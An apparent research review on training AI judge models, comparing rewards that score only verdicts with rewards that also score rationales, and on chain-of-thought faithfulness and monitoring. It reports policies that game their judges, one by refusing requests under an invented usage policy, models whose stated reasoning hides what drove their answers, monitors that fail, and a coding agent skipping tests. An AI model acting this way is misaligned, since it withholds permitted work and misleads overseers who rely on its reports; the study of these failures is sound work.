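# Scoring the reasoning of AI judges, and the risk that it hides the real basis of their verdicts

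## Judge models, their rationales, and how training reaches them

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. Developers use judges mainly where no program can check an answer, as with advice, summaries or fiction. The judge reads a prompt and one or more answers, usually writes its reasons (the rationale), and ends with a choice or a score (the verdict). When the verdicts serve as the reward for training another model, researchers call the judge a generative reward model and the model being trained the policy.

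Judges often compare answers in pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example with the prompt "What are the main causes of the French Revolution?" Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the debts from France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge chose A, and its rationale was that both answers are factually correct but A is better structured because it lists several connected causes. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B contains historical inaccuracies, such as its emphasis on the king. The judge was wrong to call B accurate, but a check that only compared its verdict with the human label would count the judgment as fully successful.

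Writing reasons takes computing time, and a judge can work without them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe a model from their own company, FuturixAI, that reads a problem and a response and returns only a probability that the final answer is correct. Training a small policy model with this probability as the reward raised its accuracy on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training on the answer key (76.9%). Agnihotri and Kapoor report that larger developers have moved toward judges that generate text. DeepSeek-V4's developers, by their account, replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative one guided by rubrics, and Kimi K3's judge writes its own rubric before ranking answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

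Accuracy is one reason to accept the extra computation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative reward models generalize better to data unlike their training data. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely smaller judges agreed with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the gold standard. Before fine-tuning, reasoning first usually increased the judges' agreement with it, but after fine-tuning the gap was much smaller.

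The difference was bigger when Liu and colleagues used the judges to train other models. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards from their own judge, but after a while their rewards from the gold standard fell. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored very well with the gold standard, but they did so by producing outputs that fooled it. One 8-billion-parameter policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note approving of the refusal. It won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

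Rationales also help developers audit a judge. A developer who sees a strange verdict can look for the mistake in the stated reasons, provided they are the real ones. Many researchers make that assumption about model reasoning in general. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers make a central claim that depends on this text accurately describing the model's computation.

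### Private reasoning and the written rationale

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges that did best reasoned in a scratchpad before giving a score. The scratchpad is separate from the answer, and users may see all of it, a summary or nothing. A judge comparing the two answers on the French Revolution might go through the causes one by one in the scratchpad and reverse its preference twice before writing a few sentences of rationale for its verdict.

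Training affects the two texts differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers of reasoning models usually reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought unsupervised. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. When a model writes its reasoning as part of an ordinary answer, training pushes that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, just as it does the rest of the answer.

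Korbak and colleagues add an argument based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through written text, because the text is the only working memory that carries results from later layers back to earlier ones. Some of the real reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the chain of thought. But comparing two short answers is probably not a hard task in this sense. A judge may well be able to settle on A before it has written a word, and it would then write its reasoning out of habit, without needing it to reach the verdict.

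In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) order what an observer might see from closest to furthest from the model's computation: the activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to users. A judge's rationale belongs to the last group. Information can be lost at each step. For example, a summary may leave out hedges and self-corrections and so look more coherent than the original.

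Private reasoning is not necessarily candid either. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that thinking drafts may be more faithful than visible outputs. But in tests that Barez and colleagues review, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompts of two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

Some judges don't separate their reasoning from their rationale. A model without a scratchpad has only its rationale to reason in, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a judge writes before its verdict as one trace.

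### Plausible, faithful, monitorable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They give the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations supplied as training data. Its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it faithful. For judge models, the definition of plausibility must also cover how convincing a rationale is to a model, since its reader may not be a person.

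Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which models gave plausible but unfaithful reasoning. Researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the position, even to wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models justified whichever option they had picked and never mentioned its position. Conversely, if a judge prefers A because A came first and says so, its rationale is faithful but implausible, because no reader would accept the order as a reason for the verdict.

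Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output. It does not have to record every operation in the network. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use substitute measures. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Lie to Me* notes that different measures can give different results on the same data, so a claim that a rationale is faithful means little without the name of the test.

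Monitorability is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes or does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility and coverage. Legibility is roughly whether an observer can follow the text, and coverage is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning that mattered. A partial account can be enough for a monitor. If a judge's private reasoning mentions that A is longer but omits five other things that swayed it, a monitor looking for a bias towards length would still succeed.

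In a nearly opposite case, Li and colleagues found that a monitor failed despite some evidence that the stated reasoning mattered. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code, then suppressed the direction in its activations that corresponded to the step "identifies a vulnerability". This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, so the step probably contributed to the answer, though this is far from proof that the whole trace was faithful. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but they matched the human three-way grade only 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have matched it 53% of the time.

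In one analysis from that test, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters inside a string would make one C function underestimate the space that two others needed, and so cause an overflow. The jury accepted this plausible but mistaken claim. Human reviewers rejected it because all three functions stop at the same null character.

In a companion study with factual questions, a monitor distinguished answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it had not. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the study did not verify that the model's reasoning was faithful. The reasoning may not even have helped the monitor, since a simple rule that used only the final answer did as well.

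### How reinforcement learning reaches the reasons

According to Hong and colleagues, the dominant way to train a judge is reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that model because it compares several attempts at the same prompt with one another.

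Training begins with a prompt and its two answers, from which the judge writes a group of separate judgments. Liu and colleagues used eight per prompt when training judges; four are enough to show the arithmetic. Each judgment receives its reward. The algorithm then standardizes the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a judgment receives that judgment's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in similar contexts and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in a single update.

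Suppose the judge produces these four judgments on the French Revolution answers, where the reference label is A:

| Reason in the rationale | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B contains historical errors | A | 1 | +0.577 |
| Both are accurate, and A has the better structure | A | 1 | +0.577 |
| A is longer | A | 1 | +0.577 |
| B tells the story more vividly | B | 0 | −1.732 |

The mean reward is 0.75. Three rewards lie 0.25 above it and one lies 0.75 below. The squared deviations are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once, which average 0.1875, so the population standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. (*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the full formula.) Dividing each deviation by 0.433 gives +0.577 for the three higher rewards and −1.732 for the lower one.

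The false statement that both answers are accurate receives +0.577 on every token, as do the true statement that B contains errors and the remark about length. Nobody scored these reasons; they were reinforced because a correct verdict came after them. The judge will now be slightly more likely to write them for similar pairs.

Verdict-only training filters reasons to some extent, because it reinforces a reason according to how often it accompanies correct verdicts. A remark about length, for example, loses credit when length points to the wrong answer. But Wang and colleagues argue that a pairwise judge can easily be right by luck because it has only two verdicts to choose from, whereas a wrong derivation in mathematics rarely ends in the right number. They found flawed reasons behind 20–30% of correct verdicts even in leading models.

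Hong and colleagues describe the weakness more precisely. A judge has to choose and weigh its criteria, then apply them carefully. In the example, the verdict depends mostly on whether the judge chooses accuracy, structure or length as the criterion. A single score for the whole judgment gives no separate credit to the words in which the judge makes that choice. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each step of a solution, but this requires another model to score the steps.

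Standardization also has side effects. If all four verdicts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when nearly all are right, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow, which is why the lone wrong verdict above has such a large effect. Some developers, including Agnihotri and Kapoor, skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages here would then be +0.25 and −0.75, but the bad reasons would still gain as much as the good one.

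### Where pressure enters

Training pushes a model to write text that scores well. This optimization pressure can affect a judge's stated reasons at several points, depending on what the reward is based on.

If the reward depends only on the verdict, training still changes both the rationale and the private reasoning, because the advantage is applied to their tokens too. But the reward never depends on how they read. Korbak and colleagues write that such reasoning faces no pressure "other than helping lead to a correct answer".

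When the rationale is scored too, its content directly affects the reward. In *R-Align* (2026), a judge earns 1 only when its verdict is right and a meta-judge, a model that grades rationales, accepts its reasons. Suppose the meta-judge accepts only the rationale about historical errors. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are +1.732 for the first judgment and −0.577 for each of the other three. The judgment that praised A's structure now gets the same negative advantage as the one that chose the wrong answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a rationale score by the verdict reward, with a similar effect.

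Wang and colleagues use a gentler reward. A right verdict receives 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main arguments match those of a human annotator, whose text serves as a reference rationale. With the bonus set at its maximum of 1, the rewards would be 2, 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages +1.414, 0, 0 and −1.414, so training would neither encourage nor discourage a right verdict with a wrong reason. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference rationales. Its method takes several judgments with the same correct verdict, assesses whether each rationale is valid and supports that verdict, and trains the judge to prefer stronger rationales to weaker ones.

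Developers can also score the private reasoning itself: its length, its style, the validity of its steps, or the absence of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides, a concern based largely on experiments with coding agents. Scoring length alone can eliminate the reasoning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a policy against a judge that never saw the policy's hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous length.

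Training pressure at one of these points can affect the others. Korbak and colleagues describe how pressure on the output can spread to private reasoning, because the same weights largely produce both. A model that learns to make its answers look good may come to write its scratchpad the same way. Raters can also put pressure on the reasoning if they see it and let it influence their ratings. In a judge without a scratchpad, the rationale is the only reasoning there is, so scoring the rationale puts pressure on that reasoning directly.

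Anyone who trains a judge therefore has to decide which of its words the reward should depend on. Some propose rewarding the rationale as well as the verdict. Others would score the verdict and keep all written reasoning out of the reward. An intermediate proposal is to score the rationale, which the judge writes for others to read, but not its private reasoning. The choice depends on whether judges' rationales already state what decided the verdict, whether scoring a rationale changes a judge's reasons or only its account of them, and whether anyone could detect the difference and undo it.

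## The case for scoring the rationale as well as the verdict

Verdict-only training rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound judgment, and a judge with only two possible verdicts will often guess right. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on half the pairs it sees and guesses at random on the rest. It will get 75% of its verdicts right, and a third of those will be lucky guesses.

People who want to score the rationale too argue that a flaw in the judge also harms the policy. Developers train the policy on the judge's verdicts, and the policy keeps producing answers until it finds what the judge favours. A flaw that lowered the judge's score on a test set by a few points then becomes a reliable way to earn reward.

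*R-Align* gives an example in which a judge compares two answers to the prompt "My presentation went terribly. I froze up in front of everyone." One answer sympathizes and offers a short bulleted list of advice. The other describes public speaking anxiety as a physiological response and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because its list is easier to scan. A policy trained on this judge could learn to write bulleted lists rather than to be kind.

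Models can answer multiple-choice and true/false questions correctly by guessing. According to Wang and colleagues, developers who train models on mathematics usually remove such questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer itself. Developers can't rewrite a comparison of two answers this way, so they need other information to tell a sound verdict from a lucky guess, and the rationale is the obvious place to look.

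### How often right verdicts come with bad reasons

Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators compared pairs of answers and wrote down their reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the criticisms in each AI judgment with the annotators'. Among right verdicts, the criticisms failed this comparison in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. On mathematics problems, the models they tested hardly ever reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

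These rates probably overstate the number of bad reasons, because a sound criticism that the annotators didn't think of counts as flawed. They also depend on the reference rationales and the grading model. *R-Align*, which used different ones, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%. Even at that rate, about one in eight of its correct verdicts comes with a rationale graded as flawed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the stronger judges in both papers.

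To train on reasons, Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to grade them. They labelled 49 judgments by hand and tried several methods. When they asked a model directly whether a judge's criticisms were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label in 36 of the 49 cases, GPT-5 mini in 24 and GPT-4o mini in 13. They then had the same models pick out the main criticisms in the judge's text and in the annotator's, and measured how much the two overlapped. Agreement rose to 45, 42 and 36 cases respectively. The sample is small, but the improvement is large for every model. This suggests that a grader needs a reference rationale, at least on questions of taste and helpfulness. Most proposals for scoring rationales use one.

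The overlap measure is F1, which combines the share of the judge's criticisms that match a human one with the share of the human criticisms that the judge found. If F1 is above 0.5, the rationale counts as a match, and a judge with the right verdict receives the bonus on top of its reward of 1. Output in the wrong format receives −1. A judge with a wrong verdict gets no bonus, because wrong verdicts almost always came with criticisms that fell short of this threshold. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, accuracy dropped.

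The paper compares two 7-billion-parameter judges trained in the same way, except that only one could earn the bonus. That judge did better on all seven benchmarks, but the gain was modest for so much extra supervision, with an average accuracy of 63.4% against 61.6%. (The paper's results table lists its average as 64.8%, but the seven scores in that row average 63.4%.)

The judges differed more when Wang and colleagues used them to choose among solutions. For each programming problem in HumanEval+, a benchmark that checks code by running it, a model wrote several solutions and a judge chose one. Without any selection, the model's solutions passed 77.1% of the time. With eight candidates, the choices of the judge trained with the bonus passed 86.0% of the time, while the verdict-only judge's choices passed only 75.0% of the time, down from 76.3% with two candidates and 75.8% with four. This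 decline is what one would expect of a judge with bad criteria, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that meets those criteria. On the MATH500 problems the gap was much smaller (67.6% against 66.0%), and the verdict-only judge did improve with more candidates.

### Matching reasons one by one

Scoring a whole rationale with a single yes or no is crude. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Alibaba's Qwen team instead counts individual reasons, using a measure it calls rationale consistency. The team took 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate reasons and discard vague ones such as "overall poor", leaving three to seven per pair. The judge under test lists five reasons before its verdict, and a grading model compares them with the annotators' reasons.

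Each human reason can match at most one of the judge's reasons, and each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason. Without this one-to-one rule, a judge could write one sweeping remark and get credit for several specific points. A match scores between 0 and 1 depending on how fully the judge's reason covers the human one. The result for a pair is:

rationale consistency = total score of the best matching ÷ number of human reasons

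The reported figure is the average over all pairs. A score of 0.25 roughly means that the judge found a quarter of what the annotators found.

One pair shows how the measure separates judges that reach the same verdict. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, based on the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The annotators read this as 100 characters and preferred answer B. They gave four reasons: A never names the game, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 matched three of the four reasons, because it counted the characters, noticed the missing name and pointed out what B had left out. o3-mini matched none of them, and instead praised B for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

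Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency. The choice of grading model made little difference, since scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked in much the same order on a second test, in which different annotators had judged creative writing.

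For training, the Qwen team uses a related score called average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons. The judge lists its reasons from most to least important. For each reason that matches a human one, the team calculates the share of matches in the list up to that point, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists three, two of which match. If the matching reasons come first, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the unmatched reason, such as a remark about emoji, comes first, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.29. A judge therefore scores higher when it puts the points that mattered to the annotators at the top.

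The final reward is this score multiplied by the verdict reward of 1 or 0, so a judge gets nothing for a wrong verdict, however good its reasons. It also gets nothing for a right verdict if none of its reasons match, whereas Wang and colleagues would still give it 1. The Qwen team also tried training on the rationale score alone, but the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The team concluded that the reward needs both parts.

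Before training, the judge's rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 pairs was 0.2505. Verdict-only training lowered it to 0.2108, and training with the combined reward raised it to 0.3718. During training, the two judges received almost the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who watched only that reward would not have noticed the growing difference in their rationale consistency.

The gain was much smaller outside the training domain. On creative writing, the combined reward raised consistency from 0.2385 to 0.2526, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.1677. Scoring the rationale therefore mostly prevented a decline on unfamiliar material and did little to bring the judge's reasoning closer to the annotators'.

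*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. This is confusing because in AI safety the term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue other goals later, which is also called scheming. The Qwen team's experiments provide no evidence that any judge had hidden goals or tried to mislead anyone.

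Judges trained with the combined reward also gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0% after verdict-only training and 79.1% with the combined reward. A 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences and avoid being swayed by style, the smaller judge gained 3.1 points and the larger gained 2.2. The Qwen team changed only the reward between the two versions, so this is a fair comparison, and it supports the claim that judges trained only on verdicts learn shortcuts that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. But the combined reward also gives the judge far more information about each pair than a single label does, which may explain some of the improvement.

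### From the judge to the policy

Better test scores for judges matter more if they affect the models that the judges train. *R-Align*, by researchers at StepFun and two Chinese universities, examines most directly whether they do. Its meta-judge uses a reference rationale to identify the difference that decided the case, then checks whether the judge's rationale names it. If the reference cites a calculation error in one answer but the judge's rationale criticizes that answer's tone, the meta-judge rejects the judge's rationale, even though both rationales favor the other answer.

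From these decisions, *R-Align* computes a rate of spurious correctness:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with rejected rationales ÷ all right verdicts

A related measure, the fidelity score, is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the rationale right. It equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

*R-Align* first compares two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The three benchmarks in the table contain pairs of answers with a known preference.

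| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A developer comparing RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B on accuracy alone would have no reason to choose one over the other. On HelpSteer3, however, RRM-32B's fidelity score is 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) ≈ 30.6%, while Qwen3-14B's is 0.741 × (1 − 0.400) ≈ 44.5%.

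The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one that another model had written in advance, and −1 otherwise. It also earned −1 for answers that were much too long, which removed one common shortcut. The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of science, code, instruction-following and general conversation, but the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

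The two judges differ in size and training as well as in their rationales, and any of these differences could have made RRM-32B easier to exploit. *R-Align* includes a better comparison, which starts from the same model and changes only the reward. Verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training that also required an acceptable rationale raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. Verdict-only training does not always make reasons worse, since it left spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 almost unchanged for the smaller Qwen3-8B judge.

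As expected, the policies trained with rationale-scored judges did better on average than those trained with verdict-only judges, though none of the policies collapsed. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the average over eight tests was 59.4 after verdict-only training and 61.7 after rationale-scored training. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, it was 57.6 and 59.7. Most of the advantage came from tests of conversation, which are graded by another judge model. On the five tests of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, which have checkable answers, the average advantage was only 1.2 points with the larger judges and 1.7 with the smaller ones. The advantage was larger on some individual tests. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the starting policy scored 67.6. Training with the smaller verdict-only judge lowered this to 58.3, while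 training with the smaller rationale-scored judge lowered it only to 64.2.

*R-Align* also reports how well each measure of a judge predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. On HelpSteer3, the linear correlation with policy quality was 0.947 for the fidelity score and only 0.366 for accuracy. These numbers make a strong case for checking rationales when choosing a judge, but they rest on very few judges. The paper does not give the exact number, but its table of policy results lists six, and adding RRM-32B makes seven, which is consistent with both correlations. The six in the table are also closely related, because they come from two base models, each trained in three ways.

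Accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of one judge, RRM-32B, which scored well on accuracy but trained a bad policy. For the six other judges, the published results give a correlation of about 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. A developer would want to catch a judge like RRM-32B, but one example cannot show how common such judges are.

The other two groups also trained policies. With the Qwen team's 30-billion-parameter judges, scoring the rationale raised the policy's result on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 62.0% to 69.1%. On the harder general prompts, the result rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, which is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues used four judge models to compare their two policies on the same benchmark. The policy trained with the rationale-scored judge won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its answers were shorter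 than the other policy's, so longer answers do not explain its wins.

### Which reasons count as right

There is often more than one good reason to prefer an answer. In the example about the French Revolution, the annotator preferred A because B contains historical inaccuracies. A judge could also defend A by pointing out that B never mentions France's debts, which is true and relevant. *R-Align*'s meta-judge would probably reject this rationale, and the judge would receive no reward for a sound judgment. This kind of training might teach judges to guess which reason the annotator happened to give.

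*R-Align* accepts that this could happen in theory but argues it seldom matters in practice. Strong reasoning models have low rates of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning on). If most pairs had several equally good justifications, these models would disagree with the references more often.

The reply is reasonable, but Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the rationales against them. It also had the lowest rate of any model, at 5.6%. GPT-5 and Claude come from other companies, so a model's preference for its own writing can't explain their agreement. Language models may still share tastes that people don't. When the Qwen team compared models with lists of human reasons, even the best model recovered only about 40% of them. The two findings are compatible, because *R-Align* measures whether a judge found the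 decisive difference, while the Qwen team measured how much of a longer list it found. Together, the findings suggest that good judges agree more on the main reason than on the rest.

A more lenient reward penalizes a missed match less. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, the judge that mentioned France's debts would lose the bonus but still receive 1 for its verdict. Hong and colleagues avoid grading altogether. They give the annotator's one- or two-sentence rationale to a copy of the judge, which acts as a teacher. The judge itself doesn't receive the rationale, but learns to imitate the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word of the judgment.

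One judge of short stories assigned a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as its next criterion. The annotator had stressed that details should be factually verifiable. Given this hint, the teacher spread its probability over several words, including "correctness", "error" and "fidelity". At other points the hint concentrated the teacher's probability on a single word. Hong and colleagues suspect that imitating the teacher at those points encourages the judge to memorize one wording, so they drop the points where the hint narrows the choice most and train on the rest. Their judges beat verdict-only judges by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories. Verdict-only training remained competitive on objective categories, where careful checking matters more than the choice of criterion. This suggests that developers can use human reasons without requiring one particular answer, and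 that the benefit is largest where people are most likely to disagree about the reasons.

The other practical worry is getting reference rationales, because human annotation is expensive and most preference datasets contain only labels. The Qwen team argues that asking annotators to write reasons adds little to their work, because dataset builders already do this to make them more careful. But the team also lists the dependence on human annotation as a limitation and thinks current models can't yet reliably replace annotators.

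*R-Align* relies on such substitutes. For datasets with human comments, Gemini 3 Pro merges the comments into one rationale. For the others, Gemini sees the two answers and the dataset's label, and has to explain why the label is right. The second method is cheap, but its references are themselves justifications written after the verdict. If the label is wrong, Gemini will still argue for it, and training will reward judges for agreeing. The researchers checked the meta-judge against people on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini's decisions to accept or reject the rationale agreed well with human ones (an F1 of 0.904). That check assumes the reference is sound, so it cannot reveal a bad one.

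Wang and colleagues try to reduce the number of human-written reasons needed for training. They split HelpSteer3 in half and used the annotators' comments from only one half. On that half they trained a second model to predict the reward, including the bonus, and then used it to score rationales on the other half. The resulting judge performed about as well as one trained with human comments throughout. The second model had to keep learning during the judge's training, because its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus on one half and rewarding only the verdict on the other worked worse than giving no bonus at all. The full method added 26% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% to that of a 32-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues warn that the comments in HelpSteer3 may not apply to people with different regional or cultural preferences.

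In mathematics, a grader can often check a rationale without a list of approved reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* presents its method as an extension of DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That system includes a "meta-verifier", which penalizes a verifier model for reporting defects that do not exist in a piece of mathematical reasoning. Training on verdicts alone could not do this reliably, since a verifier might correctly mark a proof as flawed while objecting to a valid step. Whether the step is valid does not depend on what an annotator noticed, so the objection that there can be multiple good reasons for a verdict is much weaker for proofs than for essays or advice.

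There is also the risk that judges learn to game the rationale score itself, as some of Wang and colleagues' judges did.

### Policies that deceive reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues improved their judges' reasoning in a different way. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate the reasoning and scores that gpt-oss-120b, their gold standard, gave for about 164,000 answers. A second stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only the scores and mostly taught the judges to produce well-formed output. Because no meta-judge graded the reasons, these experiments test a rationale score only indirectly, by testing whether a judge with better-supervised reasoning trains a better policy.

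The results support supervising reasons in one respect. Liu and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning on scores alone, without the imitation stage. The 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well, scoring 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without it, where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet policies trained with the judge that had learned from the stronger judge's reasoning came to score very highly with the gold standard, while policies trained with the other scored highly only with their own judge. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also performed similarly on a static test but produced very different policies.

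The amount of reasoning mattered too. Judges that learned from long reasoning traces, averaging about 980 tokens, trained policies that scored better with the gold standard than those trained by judges that learned from traces of about 43 tokens. Written criteria were not an adequate substitute for reasoning. When Liu and colleagues gave a judge without reasoning a list of criteria from the gold standard, its agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit it.

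However, these were the policies whose outputs fooled both the gold standard and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn about the pattern, but it still failed to detect the pattern. When they repeated the experiment with a judge that compares answers in pairs, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2% on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard v2, just below o3's 86.8%.

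These results weaken part of the evidence for scoring rationales. The Qwen team and Wang and colleagues both measured their policies on Arena-Hard v2, which is graded by the kind of judge model that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled. Both teams' training runs were also short, at 90 and 100 steps. The policies in Liu and colleagues' main experiment improved slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because they had found a working strategy. Steps differ in size across these studies, but a short run may end before a policy learns how to fool its judge. The tests with checkable answers are safer evidence, and on those *R-Align*'s advantage was between one and two points.

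A supporter of rationale scores could reply that imitation teaches a judge to sound like a better judge, while a meta-judge would check whether each reason is correct. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this is right. But the reference rationales in all these methods describe answers that people or models wrote before the policy's training began. A policy under optimization pressure will produce answers unlike any of them, and there are no human reasons about those answers for the judge to learn from.

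## The case for keeping reasoning out of the reward

Rewarding a judge's rationale gives the judge an incentive to write whatever its grader accepts, which is the main objection of people who want to keep reasoning out of the reward. They think a model's written reasoning is useful evidence about the model mostly because nobody has trained it to please a reader. If a grader's opinion of the reasoning affects the reward, training will improve that opinion whether or not it improves the model's behavior.

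The evidence for keeping reasoning out of the reward comes mainly from the private reasoning of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The strict form of the position would also keep a judge's written rationale out of the reward.

Korbak and colleagues compare unscored reasoning with a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training scores neither directly, but people can read the reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), explain why it might stay readable even if training doesn't reward readability. A model learns from human text before it learns to reason, so the thoughts that best help it reach an answer are likely to be in ordinary language. For example, if a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests first writes that the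 task seems hard and that it could skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them next than to write a real solution. Training that rewards the cheating will then also reinforce the thought that led to it.

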